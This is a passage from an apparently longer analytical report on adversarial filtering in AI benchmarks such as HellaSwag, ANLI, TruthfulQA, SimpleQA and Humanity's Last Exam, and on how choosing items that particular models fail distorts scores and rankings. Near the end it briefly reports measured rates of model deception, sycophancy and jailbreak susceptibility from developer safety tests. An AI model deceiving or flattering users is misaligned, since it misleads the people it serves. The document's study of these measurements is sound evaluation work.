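The classifier finds 66% of the errors that the builders inserted but only 20% of those that agents made on their own, while GPT-4.1 finds 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The classifier may therefore be detecting traces of the insertion. But the two groups of errors also differ in subject matter. Among failures on agentic tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrinks from 46 points to 12.5, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

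### How researchers use these datasets now

Language inference was once a standard test for new models, but developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting it. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that several of the datasets could still distinguish larger models from smaller ones. They also read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs where Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the label, and found every label at least somewhat open to interpretation. Keeping only the pairs that a model of this strength misses would leave mostly pairs with debatable labels.

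SNLI is now a standard example of a dataset with artifacts and is used to test remedies. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts from a hypothesis-only model. Replacing the human workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's hypotheses appear to contain many of the same clues.

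The hypothesis-only check has become routine for new datasets, and so has the inference Feng and colleagues warned about, that a dataset that passes is free of simple artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, reports that models scored between 21 and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected by chance, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The result suggests that the hypotheses alone don't give away the answers, but it can't rule out clues that combine words from the premise and the hypothesis.

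Current models have largely solved the ARC Challenge Set. The best models tested in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (Borchmann, 2025) reached 95%. Borchmann found that much of the set's apparent difficulty for recent models came from a common way of running the test, in which the model rates each option without seeing the others. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% that way and 93% when it saw all the options together. The gap between its Easy and Challenge Set scores shrank from 20 points to 5.

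Borchmann classifies 31% of the Challenge questions and 21% of the Easy ones as hard to answer without comparing the options (for example, which of several animals has the greatest mass). The original filter may have caused this difference, because both of its solvers rated each option separately. If so, the Challenge Set was especially hard for later models tested the same way.

Researchers still use the ARC Challenge Set for smaller models. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) tests a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 256 of its questions. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes the set in a comparison of open models and describes it as a test of commonsense and scientific reasoning. That description fits many of the questions, but a question is in the Challenge Set rather than the Easy Set because two solvers got it wrong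 in 2018.

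## Adversarial filtering and the test with 18 filtering models

Clark and colleagues built ARC's Challenge Set by running two fixed solvers once and keeping the questions that both missed. In the same year, another group introduced an adversarial filtering algorithm that retrains its filtering model many times as the dataset changes. Several well-known benchmarks were built with algorithms derived from this one, and researchers later ran one of those algorithms with 18 different filtering models to see how much the choice of model matters.

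### Swapping out the easy wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) made the 113,000 multiple-choice questions in *SWAG* from video captions. Each question describes the start of a scene, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and offers four endings. The right one usually comes from the video's next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written endings tend to have a recognisable style, so a program could find the right answer by picking the ending that seems human-written, without using the scene.

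To remove this artifact, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each scene. They split the questions at random into two parts, trained a group of simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and ran them on the other. Where the classifiers easily identified a wrong ending, the algorithm replaced it with one they were less likely to identify. It then repeated the process with a new random split. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly the 25% expected from guessing. This filter changes only the wrong answers, so it creates no discarded set of questions like ARC's.

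People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the models of the time scored below 60%. BERT soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found out why in *HellaSwag* by removing information from the input. BERT still scored 74.8% without the scene, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Filtering had left a recognisable style in the endings, which the classifiers used in 2018 were too weak to detect.

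Even when BERT-Large was the filtering model, its accuracy on the old endings levelled off at about 75%, because it could detect signs of machine writing in nearly all of them. When the first GPT model generated more convincing endings, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT-Large to filter them for HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

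BERT-Large's 47.3% was the best score of any model tested, even though BERT-Large had been the filter. This may be partly because human checkers later replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic, which raised BERT's accuracy. BERT was also far ahead to begin with, leading the best earlier model by about 27 points on SWAG. On HellaSwag it led by 14. The filter may have reduced its lead, although gaps also shrink when every score moves closer to chance.

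Developers still report HellaSwag scores, for example for the open model OLMo 3. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help re-examine HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. They report that 85% of the questions have utterly implausible wrong options, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", and that 8% have more than one correct option.

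They also removed the scene from each question and found that, on average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. That figure slightly overstates the problem, since a model that uses the scene can still reach the answer it would have given without it. Accuracy is a better measure. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, chose the right ending about 84% of the time with the scene and 62% without it. The filter had hidden the clues that BERT could use in 2019, but later models can use others. Feng and colleagues' warning about partial-input baselines also applies here, since a filter's failure to find a shortcut doesn't mean there is none.

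### AFLite, a filter for existing datasets

HellaSwag's method needs a program that can supply endless wrong answers. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, works on any labelled dataset because it simply removes cases. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to build Winogrande, another test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then analysed it in detail. It has four steps:

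1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and put that part aside. Use the model to convert every remaining case into a fixed list of numbers, called its features.
2. Split the remaining cases at random. Train a simple linear classifier on the features of one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each case a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of times it was in the part being predicted.
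4. Remove the cases with the highest scores, as long as they exceed a threshold such as 75%. Return to step 2 with what is left, and stop when too few cases pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

The computationally demanding language model has to process each case only once. Averaging over many splits reduces the role of luck, because the algorithm removes a case only if the classifiers solve it reliably. On SNLI, filtering in repeated rounds also made the remaining pairs harder for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT. Its accuracy was 72.1% after a simpler version of the algorithm removed the most predictable pairs in one pass, and 62.6% after the full algorithm.

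RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the unfiltered SNLI, 30 points higher than after filtering with the full algorithm. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% with a random sample of the same size. When RoBERTa was given only the hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that the filter removed many pairs with giveaway words. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard some cases that are easy for legitimate reasons.

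The paper's best evidence for AFLite comes from tests on other datasets. HANS is designed to catch models that rely on shared words. It contains pairs of sentences that share many words, but the first doesn't entail the second. On the simplest kind of pair, RoBERTa scored 94% after training on a filtered third of SNLI, 88% after training on all of it and 57% after training on a random third. On two harder kinds, it scored 46% and 39% after training on the filtered third, against 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI. Other language tests showed smaller differences, some in the opposite direction. An image model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs, slightly more than one trained on a random 40% (8.5%) but about half the score of one trained on all of ImageNet (20.6%).

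These results support filtering the data that models learn from. A model that sees fewer giveaway words in training will probably rely on them less. Le Bras and colleagues also recommend the filtered datasets as better benchmarks, which is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. Their own SNLI scores give some reason for doubt. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on the full set, by 5.6 points when RoBERTa supplied the features for the filter, and by 9.6 points when BERT did. (The models also trained on the filtered data, so the choice of test cases may not explain the whole difference.)

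### One algorithm with 18 filtering models

Phang and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale in 2021. They used each of 18 pretrained language models, ranging from about 18 million to 1.5 billion parameters, as both a filtering model and a tested model. The tasks were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. This produced 18 filtered versions of each test and 18 scores on every version.

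They adapted AFLite to filter only the test cases. They trained simple classifiers on the training data and dropped a test case if at least 75% of 64 classifiers predicted its label correctly. The tested models were trained separately on the unfiltered training data. A tested model and its filter could start from the same pretrained model, but they were never the same trained copy, so a low score could no longer come from testing a model on cases selected using that same copy.

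The filters made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would score 33%. The commonsense tests became harder too, but most models stayed well above chance.

Filtering changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the rankings under strong filters were quite different from those on the full tests. On the commonsense tests, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter.

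Some of this instability would happen with any very hard test. When all the scores lie between 35 and 45%, a few cases can move a model several places. The top five models were also already within one point of each other on the full MultiNLI test. On Cosmos QA, where full scores ranged from 42 to 88%, the order changed less. Phang and colleagues accept that noise could explain part of the reshuffling.

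Models tested on sets filtered by their own pretrained model dropped several places compared with the full test. The only exceptions were the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Noise is a poor explanation, because random changes should have moved some models in the middle of the ranking up. Even a separately trained relative of the filtering model was at a disadvantage, so a benchmark builder can't remove the bias just by retraining the baseline.

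The filters also tended to keep pairs that people disagree about. Five annotators had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI pair, and the datasets' builders kept a pair if at least three agreed, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. Average agreement on MultiNLI was 88.5% for the full test, 87.2% for the pairs left by the weakest filter and 73.2% for those left by the strongest. The pairs removed in the first round had between 90 and 91% agreement for every filter.

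Some of the pairs with low agreement may have a wrong label, but others are ambiguous or easy to misread, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Either way, the ranking on a heavily filtered test depends largely on pairs whose correct answer is open to question. The trend fits the earlier calculation of how wrong labels build up as the baseline improves.

The results are from 2021, and all 18 models are small by today's standards, so the size of the effects could differ for current models. There is less reason to expect the bias against models related to the filtering model to disappear, because it requires only that models with the same origin make similar mistakes.

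### Questions written against a live model

Some benchmark builders ask people to write new cases that a model fails. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the language-inference dataset ANLI this way in *Adversarial NLI*. An online worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The model immediately predicted the label. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, at least two other people checked the pair, and the researchers discarded it when they couldn't confirm a label.

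The collection had three rounds. Workers wrote against BERT in round 1 and against versions of RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3, and each new model had also trained on the pairs from earlier rounds. Fooling the model became harder, with confirmed errors falling from about 18% of attempts in round 1 to 8–9% in the later rounds. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while pairs that the model got right went into the training data with their labels unchecked.

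Nie and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same older data, SNLI and MultiNLI, and tested both on all three rounds:

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the ordinary test and much higher on the pairs written to fool BERT, but lower on the pairs written to fool RoBERTa. BERT necessarily scores zero on the pairs written to fool it, because the workers had to fool that same model. The RoBERTa in the table is not one of the copies the workers wrote against, but it still scores below the 33% expected from guessing on the RoBERTa pairs.

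AdversarialQA, from Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues' *Beat the AI* (2020), applies the same idea to questions about a passage of text. It has three sets of questions, one each written against BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF. When Phang and colleagues ran their 18 models on both datasets, examples written against stronger live models were generally harder for all 18. RoBERTa scored well below chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, while most of the other models were at about chance. But only two of the live models were among the 18, which Phang and colleagues consider too few for a firm conclusion about the penalty.

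### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing cases because current models fail them is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Bowman also co-authored the experiment with 18 filtering models. They worry mainly about the incentive this creates. A new model can beat the filtering model by making fewer errors or just by making different ones, because filtering has removed the cases that would expose its new errors. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the filtering model's training data, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

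ANLI's results may be an example. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet, a model with a different design, on the same data, including all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet scored higher on ANLI overall, 55.1% to 53.7%, but its lead came entirely from the two rounds written against RoBERTa. RoBERTa led by 6 points on round 1, which was written against neither model, and was slightly ahead on SNLI and MultiNLI. Someone choosing a model for ordinary language inference by the overall ANLI score alone would probably have picked the wrong one.

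Bowman and Dahl also worry about coverage. If the filtering model already handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, and a new model's trouble with it may go unnoticed. They would rather have carefully labelled tests that cover the whole task, but these are expensive if models already do well. A few thousand cases are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81%, but detecting one from 98 to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 cases with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, which helps explain why benchmark builders still use filters.

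People who defend these benchmarks mostly want them to keep changing. When Zellers and colleagues introduced HellaSwag, they proposed that researchers use the best available models to make a new version whenever one is solved. Nie and colleagues describe their method as a moving target. Regular updates keep a test difficult and limit how long any one model is the filter. But each version still has its own filtering model, so a comparison made on that version has the same bias.

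The better arguments for ANLI are that its human checks protect against some of the wrong labels that AFLite would keep, and that its pairs are useful for training. BERT's score on round 1 rose from zero to 44% after it trained on that round's training pairs. Someone who wants to repair a model's weaknesses has good reason to collect its failures, whether or not those failures rank models fairly.

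Using several filtering models could spread the penalty more evenly. Nie and colleagues tried a limited form of this in rounds 2 and 3, pitting each attempt against a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models still scored far below chance, so the copies evidently shared many weaknesses. Phang and colleagues suggest a mixture of unrelated models, which might work better, but they point out that it would take more resources and would still favour cases on which annotators disagree. For those cases, they propose collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, instead of marking it against the majority answer.

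Bowman and Dahl allow for adversarial competitions in which each system faces its own attackers, who try to find valid cases that defeat it, and the organisers compare how hard each system is to defeat. In a 2022 summary of their work, Phang and colleagues advise benchmark builders to "tread carefully" with adversarial methods.

### Measuring difficulty in other ways

Human performance offers a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the filtering model. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score called AdvScore, which is high for questions that skilled people answer correctly and models do not. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. The chance of a correct answer is

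P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. The function σ converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here μ is the chance that a typical above-average person answers correctly minus the chance that a typical above-average model does. κ rewards questions that reveal a lot about skill, and δ penalises questions on which the most skilled people's chances of success vary widely, since these may be ambiguous.

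Sung and colleagues used this score to compare four datasets designed to be hard for models. Bamboogle and FM2 had had negative scores since 2022, meaning that models did better on them than people. TrickMe, an older set, had fallen sharply since 2020 but was still positive at 0.13. Their own new dataset, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, but this ranking needs some caution because they had rewarded AdvQA's question writers for high AdvScores. The score also depends on which models take part, and the ten in this study were no newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3. A builder who keeps only the highest-scoring questions is still choosing questions that those particular models fail.

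Another proposal is to report accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, plot these accuracies as a curve. They measure a case's difficulty by the average error of a collection of earlier models. If p(h) is the share of the full set at difficulty h, and R(h) is a model's accuracy at that level, its score on the full set is

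R = Σ p(h) × R(h)

A test with too many hard cases has the wrong p(h), which can be replaced with the correct shares. In one experiment, the researchers added hard images to both the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An image classifier scored 69.1% on the harder test. Reweighting its curve gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original test, close to the classifier's actual score of 76.7%.

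This works only if the cases at each level are a fair sample of the original cases at that level. The researchers broke this condition when they also balanced the types of image among the added hard cases, and one estimate was then wrong by nearly 4 points.

A filter that keeps only the baseline's failures violates the condition completely. In the constructed example with random variation, the auditor could split her 300 retained transcripts into easier and harder groups and give each group its original weight. A's recorded score would still be zero in both groups, and so overall. The scores for B and C could also remain wrong, because any overlap with A among transcripts of the same difficulty would remain after reweighting.

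## Truthfulness questions chosen because one developer's models failed them

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, two widely used tests of whether language models give true answers, also consist largely of questions that particular models got wrong. Those models all came from OpenAI, but researchers use the tests to compare models from many developers.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure how often models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false statements that are likely in a model's training text. A model that learns the text better may produce more of them.

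The TruthfulQA researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested each one several times on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learnt about the model's errors to write another 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on it first. The main results combine the two sets, and an appendix reports them separately.

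Their most surprising finding was that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The table shows average truth scores, where 1 means that every answer was true. (The filtered scores are calculated from the other two columns.)

| Family | Parameters | All 817 questions | Filtered (437) | Unfiltered (380) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
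| | 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| | 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| | 175 billion (used as filter) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-Neo/J, similar to GPT-3 but with different training data | 125 million | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | 2.7 billion | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| | 6 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
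| UnifiedQA, trained to answer questions | 60 million | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| | 220 million | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| | 770 million | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| | 2.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The filter lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score the most. The model scores 0.14 lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, and no other model in the table has a gap above 0.09. On all 817 questions it comes last, 0.05 below the largest GPT-Neo/J model and 0.08 below the largest GPT-2. On the unfiltered questions it is within 0.02 of both, so most of its apparent disadvantage against other families comes from the filter.

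The finding that larger models are less truthful mostly holds on the unfiltered questions, where the largest model in each of the four families is still less truthful than the smallest. The trend within GPT-3 is weaker. Its score falls by 0.09 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.12 on all 817 questions, and the model with 6.7 billion parameters now has the lowest score, although its difference from the largest is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-Neo/J gives better evidence because Lin and colleagues did not use it to filter questions, and its score falls by 0.10 from the smallest model to the largest.

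The filter still influenced the unfiltered questions somewhat, since their writers had just seen which questions fooled GPT-3. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether the form of the questions was causing the models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of where fortune cookies did. Larger models did better on these trivia questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

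A more important qualification comes from the scoring rule rather than the filtering. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "I have no comment" is scored as fully truthful. So is "You smash a mirror", the smallest GPT-3's answer when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest model made more false claims than the smallest, but it also gave informative answers more often (98% compared with 73%), and a higher share of its answers were both true and informative (18% compared with 14%).

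The effect of the filter also depended on the prompt. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 a different prompt, with instructions to avoid common myths and to decline to answer unless it was certain. The model then scored about 0.58 on the filtered questions and 0.60 on the unfiltered ones, partly because it declined more often. A filter can therefore lower a model's score under one prompt and hardly change it under another.

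Other groups tested several newer models and found that the largest versions were more truthful than the smaller ones. The original trend therefore describes an earlier generation of models, most of which were trained only to predict text.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The person writing a question saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until late in the project, when the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two people agreed. Wei and colleagues estimate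 that about 3% of the finished questions have a wrong or disputable answer.

This filter is looser than TruthfulQA's, because a question can be kept even if three of the four models answer it correctly. GPT-4o still got 38% right. But at least one model must answer wrongly, and declining to answer does not count, so the filter favours questions on which OpenAI's models guess wrongly over those on which they admit they don't know.

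This selection matters when developers use SimpleQA to measure how often models make things up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives wrong-answer rates of 52% for GPT-4o and 40% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The rate for GPT-4o would probably be lower on questions chosen without GPT-4 models.

Wei and colleagues had made SimpleQA's questions hard for GPT-4o, so they ran Anthropic's Claude models as "a good sanity check" on whether the test was fair to other developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly, and they concluded that it was probably challenging for leading models in general.

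The check makes it unlikely that the questions are hard only for OpenAI's models, but it doesn't measure how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score. That would require scores for both models on questions chosen without OpenAI's models, where GPT-4o's lead of 9 points might have been larger. Part of the lead also reflects Claude's greater caution. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, but of the questions each attempted, Claude got 45% right and GPT-4o 38%.

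### Filtering again with three developers' models

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted.

Correcting the test also made it easier, so they used a new filter to keep it difficult. It consisted of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When several questions shared a source, the team preferred one that all three models had answered wrongly. In a final step they dropped questions that all three had answered correctly, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. (These scores are F-scores, which combine the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of those it attempts.)

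The average score hardly changed from the original SimpleQA, but three models did significantly worse. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the filtering models, and the two Claude models are successors of another. This is consistent with the earlier experiment by Phang and colleagues, in which models related to the filter dropped in the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third filtering model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The team also changed the topics and some of the answers, so the filter may not account for all the losses.

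Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new test, 3.3 points ahead of GPT-5. The revision by Haas and colleagues did not create this lead, which was 4.6 points on the original test. Filtering with three companies' models spreads the disadvantage more widely, but developers with no model in the filter still avoid it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also filtered its factual questions, keeping only those that were still challenging for models.

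### Removing one family's votes

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured this kind of bias directly in *M-GATE*, using a grammar test. The test has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error, and a model has to say whether each sentence contains one. Linguists wrote the sentences and tried them on five models from different developers. A sentence qualified if at least two of the models misjudged it. Other linguists then checked the qualifying sentences, and the hardest of those they approved went into the test.

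To find out whether this put the five developers at a disadvantage, Burkert and colleagues removed one model's vote at a time. For Google, for example, they kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the four models from other companies. They rescored every model on those sentences and calculated

shift = average gain of Google's models − average gain of all other models

A positive shift means the original selection had lowered the family's scores. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means every answer is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

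| Family | Model used in the filter | Sentences kept, of 3,000 | Shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.022 | +0.013 to +0.032 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.068 | +0.060 to +0.077 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.069 | +0.058 to +0.079 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.113 | +0.094 to +0.133 |

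The shifts for OpenAI and Google are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about 0.03 to 0.04, and OpenAI's shift is in its models' favor. The votes of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash therefore do little to explain where these companies' models rank overall.

Despite these small averages, the filtering may still have lowered the scores of the models used to do it. The published results include more than 20 OpenAI entries, most of them for models much newer than GPT-4o, and these newer models may make different mistakes. GPT-4o itself scores −0.24 on the full test, which is worse than guessing.

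These results also don't show that such filters are harmless in general, since the other three families had larger shifts. A gain the size of xAI's would lift Grok 4.3 from −0.07 to about zero, past roughly a dozen other models. Grok 4.1 Fast is not on the leaderboard, so the whole xAI shift comes from other xAI models. DeepSeek's shift is still 0.058 when the model used for filtering is excluded. Meta's shift barely changes, but the published results list only one other Meta model.

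The check may also understate the bias. It removes sentences that needed a family's vote to qualify, but the builders had ranked the qualifying sentences by how many of the five models they fooled. A family's own model therefore still influenced which of the remaining sentences entered the test. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the selection from the full pool of candidates.

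Burkert and colleagues also tested five newer models on 541 sentences that at most one of the original five models had got wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on these sentences, compared with 0.18 on the main test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.91, compared with 0.30, so the gap between the two models almost disappeared. The researchers describe these sentences as typical errors, but they had excluded the ones that several models got wrong. Scores on a representative sample would probably fall between those on the two tests.

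### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers also test new models on cases that their earlier models handled badly. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that its recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, and introduces a harder set called Production Benchmarks. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, says OpenAI built this set around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Both the update and the GPT-5.2-Codex card warn that error rates on the set do not represent ordinary use.

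The warning is about the level of the scores, but this kind of selection can also distort comparisons between an old model and a new one. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all requests, and the new model fails half of the requests that the old one fails. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model fails 100% and the new one 50%, so the new model seems to be a great improvement. A test made only of the new model's failures would reverse the result.

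Part of such a gain is regression to the mean, because some of the old model's failures were bad luck. Rerunning the old model on the same cases removes that part. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of its earlier models, which should help. But a rerun does not remove the advantage Bowman and Dahl describe, which a new model gets just from having different weaknesses.

A new model can still do worse on such a test. GPT-5's fast version scored significantly lower than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity. GPT-5.2 improved especially on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had scored low. These are obvious areas for a developer to work on, but if the low scores were partly due to chance, some improvement would be likely even without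 that work.

OpenAI used a less risky filter on a test of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. If those models include every model in the comparison, the filter can't change their ranking, because they all lose the same number of successes.

One test of gender bias uses more than 600 prompts that often produced biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes them as about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, and divides each model's score by ten to estimate its bias in practice. That estimate may be right for GPT-4o-mini but too low for other models. Suppose two models each give biased answers 1% of the time in ordinary use. On prompts chosen for the first model's bias, the first might be biased 10% of the time and the second 4%. Dividing by ten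 would give the correct 1% for the first model but only 0.4% for the second.

Fresh samples of real use avoid these problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts like those that had led to deceptive answers, and also measured deception in a large sample of new conversations. In that sample, the reasoning version's deception rate was 1.6%, significantly lower than GPT-5.1's and slightly lower than GPT-5's.

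The GPT-5 card reports results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, from both a fixed test and early tests with real users. On the fixed set of messages that could prompt a sycophantic reply, GPT-5's fast version scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In the tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so in this case the fixed test did not exaggerate the improvement.

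## Humanity's Last Exam and the concentration of wrong answer keys

SimpleQA accepted a question if one of four models answered it wrongly. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, was much stricter and required nearly every model to fail. Models can fail a question because it is very hard or because its recorded answer is wrong, and auditors have since found many wrong answers in the exam's answer key.

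### How the organisers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Experts wrote questions in their own fields, each with a rationale and a short answer that a program could check. Several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried each question before it could move to the next stage.

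The rule depended on the type of question. An exact-match question, which asks for something like a number or a name, went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. (The main text of the paper words the multiple-choice rule differently and requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing.)

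Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, and the current exam contains 2,500. Reviewers did not have to check a rationale fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The exam had 3,000 questions at its release in January 2025 and 2,700 in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. Scale Labs reports that, after the release, the organisers used search-equipped models from OpenAI and Perplexity to find questions that a web search could answer, then removed them and replaced some from a backup pool. So a second group of models also influenced which questions stayed.

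### What the first scores measured

In the original paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, at 8%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design", because the organisers had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the few points the models scored to randomness, since a model that failed a question at submission may get it right on another run. They also warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

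A first score of a few per cent is closer to a retry rate, like the baseline's second run in the constructed example, than to the share of hard expert questions that a model could answer. At least one model gave the recorded answer on roughly four out of five of the 70,000 attempts. That figure isn't a fair measure of ability either, because contributors were trying to defeat the models and could keep rewording a question until they did.

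### How a wrong key gets past the models

One of the exam's questions was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave "less than 1", on the grounds that different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who audited the exam in *HLE-Verified*, point out that this confuses a hardware effect with the algorithm, for which the rate is exactly 1. Under the original key, a model that correctly answered 1 would be marked wrong, which would help the question qualify as hard.

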